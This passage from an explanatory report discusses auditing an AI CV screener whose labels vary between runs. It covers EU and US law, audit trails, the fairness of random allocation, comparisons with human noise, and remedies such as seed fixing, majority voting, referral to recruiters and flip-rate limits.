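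These powers also depend on member states establishing authorities to exercise them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) expected most states to miss the 2 August 2026 deadline for doing so, and the process to continue for months or years.

### Access to one's own data

For now, an applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the personal data the employer holds about her, normally within a month. That should include her CV and, if the employer kept them, the label and the model's comments about her. This copy may be more useful than any explanation for establishing what happened. But the right covers only data that exists, and it doesn't oblige the employer to record the seed or software version needed to replay the decision.

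Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. An employer might answer that a recruiter made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that defence in *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21, 2023), ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it.

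In February 2025, the Court explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that the company might instead tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

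That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual, and for the CV screener it would have to describe a change in probability. The case did not involve a system that gives different answers on different runs. However, the screener's procedure includes a random draw, so an employer that left it out would give an incomplete account. The ruling doesn't require anyone to repeat the decision to find out how stable it was.

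The Court also ruled that a company relying on a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An applicant may therefore never see the employer's prompt, but the employer can't use secrecy to withhold it from the authority.

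### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has detailed rules on reasons for credit decisions, though they don't cover hiring. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

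The commentary lets the lender choose how to select those reasons. One method is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the pass mark, and another is to use the average of all applicants instead. As with Shapley values, the choice of baseline can change which factors appear in the letter.

These rules fit a scoring formula much better than a language model that draws its answer at random. If a lender used a system like the CV screener, it could list the factors that lowered an applicant's chance of approval, but those factors would not explain the random draw. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the recorded information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months, much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. But it does not require lenders to record a seed or server configuration, or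 to test repeated runs.

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. SR 11-7 asked banks to validate their models, monitor them in use and document them well enough for someone unfamiliar with them to understand how they work. It did not specifically ask for repeated runs of identical inputs or for records that would let an auditor replay a decision. Supervisors can replace such guidance without new legislation, so an auditor should check which version applied on the date of the decision.

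### What real audits examined

An auditor can complete a bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 with very little evidence. According to Cen and Alur, the city's rules require the auditor to use historical data from the tool's use, and allow test data only if there isn't enough history for a statistically significant result. The rules don't specify which statistical model to use to determine significance, or whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

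The auditor can't infer an applicant's sex or ethnicity, so each calculation excludes anyone whose relevant details are missing. The employer may also exclude periods of data if it discloses the choice. The required figures are rates and scores for each group, so an auditor can calculate them from a table of past results without having the prompt or the weights, or running the system again.

Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. They checked whether companies had met the law's requirements, such as publishing an audit, but did not check whether a tool would label the same CV the same way twice.

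A state audit office can look further inside an organisation. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which has a legal right to government records, examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used and found that only three met all its basic requirements. Its framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. Reviewing IT controls includes asking who can change a system and whether anyone checks the changes, which an auditor needs to know when the system's decisions vary.

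### Tamper-evident audit trails

When auditors do get records, the records are often scattered. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate the complaint months later, the bank needs to know which model was live, which prompt it used and who approved the release. In many organisations, that information is spread across experiment trackers, deployment logs, configuration files and emails.

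One proposal is to keep a single chronological record, called an audit trail. Small programs attached to the training, deployment and serving software add an entry whenever something relevant happens, such as a new prompt going live. People also add entries when they approve a release, waive a control or attest to a fact, and they must give their reasons. Each entry has a time, an author and the identifiers of the model, dataset and deployment it concerns. An auditor can filter the trail by deployment and see whether a change came before or after its approval.

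To make tampering visible, the software links the entries in a hash chain:

h_n = SHA-256(entry_n, h_(n−1))

Here h_n is the hash stored with entry n, h_(n−1) is the hash of the previous entry, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Suppose the employer's trail records that a stricter job description went live on 4 March and that the screener rejected the applicant on 9 March. If somebody later changes the first date to 12 March, so that the new description seems too late to have affected her, the hash of that entry will no longer match the value stored in the next one.

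A hash chain alone offers little protection against the employer. Whoever controls the whole file can change the date and recalculate every later hash, and the chain will still pass the check. They can also delete the most recent entries, because no later entry refers to them. Ojewale and colleagues mention stronger versions, in which each organisation signs its entries or an outside timestamping service keeps copies of the hashes. If the employer had sent its latest hash to an outsider every Friday, it could secretly rewrite at most a week of entries.

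A chain cannot detect an entry that was false from the start or an event that nobody recorded. Ojewale and colleagues stress that an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If the pass rate fell after 4 March, the auditor would have to run the same CVs with both job descriptions to find out whether the new text caused the drop.

The proposal lets companies keep some information secret from each other. A provider could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own trail, with the model version and a few hashes, while keeping the full entry private. The employer's auditor could then confirm that the provider had recorded a server update on a certain date without learning what the update contained. This would help reveal changes made under an unchanged model name, which customers can't currently see, but only if providers chose to take part.

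The design doesn't record enough for an auditor to replay a decision. To protect privacy, the demonstration software stores a hash of each request and response, with an optional short preview, instead of the full text. An auditor who has a copy of a request can use the hash to check that nobody altered it, but can't recover a lost text from the hash. Ojewale and colleagues also don't aim to preserve every low-level setting, and in some systems one of those settings can change a label. For a replay, the employer would need a separate, restricted store for the full texts and configurations. The software is a small working example, and its developers leave the study of how auditors would use such trails in practice to later research.

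### A minimum evidence file for the CV case

An employer that wants an outsider to be able to examine its screener's decisions could keep the following:

1. The decision record. For each applicant, this contains the exact text that reached the model, including the CV, instructions and retrieved job description, along with the complete output, the label and the time. If the employer ran the CV more than once, the file should contain every run.
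2. The configuration. This includes the model snapshot, the service that ran it, the temperature and the other settings. The employer should add the seed and the software and hardware versions if it controls them or the provider discloses them.
3. The log probabilities of the two labels, if the service returns them.
4. The path from label to decision. The file should contain the version of the rule that turned the label into a rejection, and the name of anyone who reviewed or overrode it.
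5. The change record for prompts, job descriptions, models and settings, with dates and approvals. It should also include every notice from the provider.
6. Repeated-run results. The employer should keep the individual labels and dates from its reference cases, not just an average. When someone complains, it should also run that person's stored input at least 100 times as soon as possible, before the system changes.
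7. The validation report, with the number of runs per test case and the test cases themselves.
8. A list of what is missing and why, signed by a named person. "The provider does not disclose its server software" and "we deleted this after six months" are different answers, and the auditor needs to know which one applies.

The employer can assemble most of this evidence without the provider's help. It should send a hash of each day's decision records to an outsider on the same day. Some evidence has to be collected at the time, because nobody can later recover a retrieved job description or random seed that the software discarded, or collect a baseline for March once the month is over.

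Keeping this file conflicts with privacy because it holds the full CVs of rejected applicants. Removing their names would reduce the risk but change the input, and a name can affect the score. The employer therefore has to keep the exact text for as long as a replay might be needed. It can encrypt the file, record everyone who opens it, and delete it once the deadline for bringing a claim has passed. If applicants have a year to bring a claim, the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period is too short.

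## When is a varying decision a defect?

An auditor could use the evidence file to establish that two runs on the applicant's CV produce different decisions 49.5% of the time. Whether that is a fault depends on what the employer owes her. On the strictest view, identical facts must always lead to the same decision. Others argue that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs nobody, or that chance is sometimes the fairest way to decide.

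### Like cases alike

On the strict view, any change of label on identical facts is a defect, because like cases deserve like treatment and no difference between the cases can justify the change. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) applies this principle to criminal courts, where a defendant's sentence "shouldn't depend on which judge he gets". According to The Conversation, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman extended the idea to any system meant to speak with "one voice", such as an insurer's pricing department, and called unwanted variation "noise". An auditor can apply the strict view without knowing which label is right.

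When a question has a definite answer, it is hard to dispute that a varying decision is a defect. If a CV lists the required licence and the screener finds it on only one of two runs, the other run was wrong.

A true borderline case is harder to judge. Suppose two applicants are equal in every respect that matters for the job, and each has a 0.55 chance of being labelled FIT. If one passes and the other fails, the one who fails has a complaint. But the principle doesn't determine which label both should have received, and the employer could satisfy the principle by rejecting both. If only one interview place is left, the employer can't give them the same result without leaving the place empty, so the closest it can come is to give them the same chance.

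Setting the temperature to 0 would remove the random draw but not the difficulty. The employer would treat identical CVs the same way, but could still reach opposite decisions on nearly identical ones. An applicant whose FIT score is 0.001 ahead would normally pass every time, and one whose score is 0.001 behind would normally fail every time, even if nobody could name a relevant difference between them.

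### One arbitrary decision or many

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman reject the premise that an arbitrary decision wrongs the applicant. They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and conclude that the complaint is usually that the selection method serves the employer's own aims badly. The employer may lose good staff as a result, but it has no general duty to applicants to pursue its own aims efficiently, so a pointless rejection does not by itself wrong the person rejected. An employer may still wrong people who relied on its announced criteria if it then ignores them, and rejecting someone because of her race is wrong whether or not it is arbitrary.

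On this view, an arbitrary exclusion becomes a moral problem when many employers repeat it. A recruiter with an irrational dislike of career changers keeps them out of one job, but a screening system with the same fault can keep them out of a job at every employer that uses it. Shutting someone out of much of the labour market requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule can't provide one.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, measure this with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects. Suppose five employers each interview a quarter of the same 1,000 applicants. If all five use one ranking that never varies, they choose the same 250 people, and the other 750 get no interview anywhere. If each employer chose its 250 at random, only about 237 people would get no interview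 (1,000 × 0.75⁵). Real employers fall somewhere in between, but many share suppliers. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the hiring vendor HireVue.

Variation between runs can therefore reduce the harm that concerns Creel and Hellman. If 20 employers ran the applicant's CV independently with the same instructions, the chance that all 20 would reject her would be about one in 8.6 million (0.45²⁰). If the screener ran at temperature 0 and her FIT score were clearly behind, all 20 would reject her. An auditor who insists on perfect consistency in a widely used screener may make exclusion more systematic.

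*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) disputes that a single arbitrary decision is harmless, treating it as a type of unfairness that raises serious doubts about the legitimacy of automated decisions. Creel and Hellman's argument is also much weaker for public bodies, because it depends on an employer's freedom to pursue its own aims badly, which a benefits office deciding on legal entitlements does not have.

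### Allocating by chance on purpose

Jain and colleagues go further and argue that fairness sometimes requires chance. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's concept of a claim. A person has a claim to something if fairness requires that she receive it, for example because of her need or merit. When there isn't enough for everyone with a claim, a lottery gives each of them at least a chance. On Broome's account, a fair allocation must give people with stronger claims a better chance, without letting those claims completely override weaker ones.

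Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of surviving with it are 0.51 and 0.49. If the hospital gives it to the first without a lottery, the second has no chance of getting it, despite having an almost equally strong claim. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim can also be very unfair, because someone with a very weak claim might win. In Jain and colleagues' version of his example, a patient with a 0.01 chance of survival could win the kidney over one with a 0.99 chance.

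One proposal is a partial lottery, which excludes the strongest and weakest claims from the random draw. With 400 applicants and 100 interview places, the top 50 applicants might each get a place outright. The next 100 would enter a weighted lottery for the other 50 places, and the remaining 250 would not get an interview.

Choosing by chance among people near a cut-off can make selection only slightly less accurate, because predictions there distinguish people poorly. Jain and colleagues tested this on Swiss records from 2003, with the aim of giving help to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. When they selected the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of those selected did stay unemployed that long. The partial lottery described above lowered that figure by only 0.8%. In another version, they trained 11 models on different samples of the data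 and held a lottery among people whom only some of the models selected. With one type of model, this allocated 32% of the places by chance, and the share of those selected who stayed unemployed fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%.

The argument applies only to scarce goods. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a court has to judge each defendant separately, not against other defendants. Whether the argument applies to the CV screener depends on whether interview places are limited. If the employer can interview only 20 people, a lottery may be a fair way to choose among near equals. If FIT means only that an applicant meets the requirements, and everyone labelled FIT goes through, nothing is scarce and there is no reason for a lottery.

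### Is accidental variation a fair lottery?

An employer might defend an inconsistent screener by saying that it gave everyone a chance. Random sampling at temperature 1 comes closest to meeting Broome's conditions, because a wider lead for FIT gives an applicant a better chance and no applicant's chance is exactly zero. But the odds depend on a technical setting. The applicant's chance is 0.55 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 0.1, although her claim to an interview is the same.

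Variation from server load at temperature 0 fails both conditions. It can change a decision only when scores are nearly tied, so an applicant whose FIT score is 0.20 behind has no chance, even if her claim is almost as strong as that of someone who passes. Among nearly tied applicants, the odds depend on rounding and server traffic rather than on the strength of their claims.

People also need to be able to check that a lottery is fair. The organiser should announce in advance who takes part and what the odds are, and draw only once so that nobody can discard an unwelcome result. When decisions vary with server load, nobody has announced a lottery or knows the odds, and a recruiter who reruns surprising labels gives some applicants a second draw.

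Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for deliberate chance on similar grounds. A person's inconsistent decisions need not reflect the strength of people's claims, and social bias often concentrates the bad outcomes on marginalised groups. Accidental variation in software need not reflect the strength of claims either, and an auditor would have to test whether it concentrates bad outcomes on marginalised groups.

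### The comparison with people

Employers may also reply that people are inconsistent, and strong evidence supports this. In 1974, Partridge and Eldridge sent identical case files to 50 federal judges in the Second Circuit, the court region that includes New York. In 16 of the 20 representative cases, the judges disagreed on whether to imprison the defendant. In one case, the sentences ranged from 3 to 20 years, with a median of 10. Twelve judges gave 15 years or more and twelve gave 8 years or less, so a few extreme judges don't explain the spread. Parole would have narrowed the differences in time served, but the earliest possible release in that case still ranged from one year to six years and eight months.

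Businesses have similar problems. For *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) asked about 120 professionals at two financial organisations to put a dollar value on the same cases. They measured the difference between two people's values as a share of the average, so $600 and $1,000 differ by 50%. Executives expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the average was 48% at one organisation and 60% at the other. At an insurance company described in a later book by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, the median difference was 55% between underwriters' prices and 43% between claims adjusters' payouts, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*.

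All these figures compare different people, while rerunning a model is more like asking one person twice. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* calls agreement between examiners reproducibility and one examiner's agreement with herself repeatability. Partridge and Eldridge explicitly left out inconsistency within a single judge, but Kahneman and colleagues report such inconsistency in other professions. Software developers who estimated the time for the same task on two days gave figures that differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice, their two ratings had a correlation of only 0.61.

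An auditor who wants to know whether the screener is steadier than a recruiter should compare two runs of the screener on the same CV with two readings by one recruiter, far enough apart that she has forgotten the first. If the auditor wants to know whether automation made an applicant's result depend less on luck, the comparison should be with readings by two different recruiters, because either of them might have read the applicant's CV.

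Both comparisons require giving the people and the model the same CVs, instructions and possible answers. The underwriters' 55% can't be compared with the 5.6% of labels that were unusual for GPT-6 Luna, because two underwriters could quote very different prices and still both accept the customer.

An AI screener could outperform human recruiters in a fair comparison and still do more harm, because it can repeat the same mistake at every company that uses it, whereas recruiters at different companies make different mistakes. Kahneman and colleagues argue for replacing people with formulas mainly because a formula always returns the same output for the same input, an advantage that a language model lacks if it draws its labels at random.

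### Fixing the seed

The easiest remedy is to fix the random seed, if the service allows it. On every run, the system would then reject the applicant if the seed produces a draw of 0.57, just above her 0.55 chance of FIT, or pass her if it produces 0.30. Her result is still arbitrary, but an auditor who repeats the run with the employer's seed will measure a flip rate of zero. Running the CV with 100 different seeds would reveal the problem, because about 55 of the runs would return FIT.

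If the employer uses one seed for everyone, the 0.57 becomes a cut-off, so everyone with a chance of FIT above 0.57 passes and everyone else fails. Another seed might have put the cut-off at 0.10 or 0.90, so one accidental number would affect the whole pool of applicants. If a vendor set the same seed for all its clients, employers with identical instructions would also reject the same people.

### Voting over several runs

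An employer could instead run each CV several times and use the most common label. With three runs, the applicant gets FIT if all three runs return it or exactly two do:

0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.575

The vote raises her chance of passing from 55% to about 57%. Two separate votes on her CV would still disagree 48.9% of the time, compared with 49.5% for two single runs. The table shows the chance of winning a majority vote, assuming independent runs.

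| Chance of FIT on one run | 3 runs | 11 runs | 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 84% |
| 30% | 22% | 8% | Under 0.1% |

Voting takes few runs for applicants whose labels were already fairly steady, but for this applicant it would take about 270 to raise the chance of FIT to 95%. If the model returns its label immediately and the service provides log probabilities, the employer can get the same result from one request by choosing the more probable label.

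A steadier label may still be wrong. If a suitable applicant has a 30% chance of FIT because the model misjudges her, a majority vote over 11 runs cuts that chance to 8%. In Chejarla's experiments on exam, maths and trivia questions, a single answer at temperature 0 was correct 76.4% of the time. Taking the most common of three randomly sampled answers gave 76.3%, and taking the most common of ten gave 77.5%. Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one, at $0.71 per 1,000 questions instead of $0.07.

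### Referring unstable cases to a person

Cooper and colleagues note that a vote can't remove arbitrariness when the voters are evenly split, so their system declines to decide such cases. They train many models on different random samples of the same data and calculate each person's self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree about her:

SC = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

Here B is the number of models, and B₀ and B₁ are how many of them give each label. They designed the measure for retrained models, but it also works for repeated runs. If 100 runs give the applicant 55 FIT labels and 45 NOT FIT, her self-consistency is 0.50, close to the minimum. In their experiments, the system declined to decide when self-consistency was below 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree to reach that threshold.

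The main drawback is the number of cases left for people. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, almost half of the cases would fall below 0.75 with one common type of model. On a census dataset, the system was wrong on 8% of the cases it decided, while individual models were wrong on 17% of all cases. The system would have been wrong on close to 40% of the cases it declined, so referral avoided many likely mistakes but left the hardest cases to people. Cooper and colleagues reduced referrals by averaging groups of models before checking whether the groups agreed, but the error rate on the decided cases then rose to 14%.

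Chejarla's three-answer rule uses a second prompt and a second model because repeated samples from one model tend to repeat its mistakes. The rule handled 70% of questions automatically but still acted on 16% of the first model's errors.

A recruiter who receives a referred CV may be as inconsistent as the screener, but she can do things a rerun can't, such as ask the applicant about the gap in her employment. She should read the CV before seeing the labels, so that they don't influence her. If she still can't separate the remaining candidates and there are too few places, the employer could hold an announced lottery.

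### Standards an auditor could apply

Neither the EU AI Act nor New York City's Local Law 144 sets a maximum flip rate, so the auditor and the employer have to agree on one before testing. It should be lower when an error would do more harm. The limits below are illustrative.

| Use of the screener | Highest acceptable chance that two runs disagree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a fact, such as whether a CV lists a licence | Zero, with enough tests to rule out 1% | One of the two answers must be wrong |
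| Rejecting applicants without human review | 1% on average, plus a limit for each person | The applicant loses the opportunity and may never learn why |
| Choosing the order in which a recruiter reads every CV | 10% on average | The recruiter can still correct a mistake |

A limit on average disagreement isn't enough for automatic rejections, because an average of 1% could mean that 20 out of 1,000 applicants have an even chance of passing while everyone else's label never changes. The employer could add a rule for near ties, such as that nobody with a 20% or higher chance of being labeled FIT should normally be rejected automatically.

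To apply that rule, the employer could run each CV labelled NOT FIT up to 14 times in total and refer it to a person as soon as one run returns FIT. An applicant with a 20% chance of FIT on each run would get 14 rejections in a row only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). The drawback is extra referrals, because about a quarter of applicants with only a 2% chance of FIT on each run would also reach a recruiter (1 − 0.98¹⁴). A three-run check would take less computation but would automatically reject the constructed applicant 9% of the time (0.45³), compared with about once in 70,000 times for the 14-run check.

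The auditor should also compare flip rates between groups, because two groups can have the same selection rate even when chance affects one more than the other. Suppose the screener always accepts half of the men and always rejects the other half, but gives every woman a 50% chance on each run. Both groups have a selection rate of 50%, so a bias audit based on those rates would find no difference. But if the screener is run twice, its decision will change for half of the women, on average, and for none of the men.

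Differences of this kind occur in only some real datasets. In the census dataset, Cooper and colleagues found lower self-consistency for men than for women, with an average gap of 0.127 when they matched the two groups by rank. The corresponding gap between racial groups in the COMPAS data was only 0.007. To detect a difference between disagreement rates of 4% and 8%, an auditor needs about 550 CVs from each group, each run twice, for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate.

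A higher flip rate doesn't always put a group at a disadvantage, because some of its members may pass by luck when a steady system would have rejected them. Cooper and colleagues also argue that referring more cases from one group can be better than deciding them arbitrarily. An auditor who finds unequal flip rates should therefore check whether the screener has less relevant information about one group or makes more errors on its CVs, and whether more of that group's applicants fall near the cut-off.
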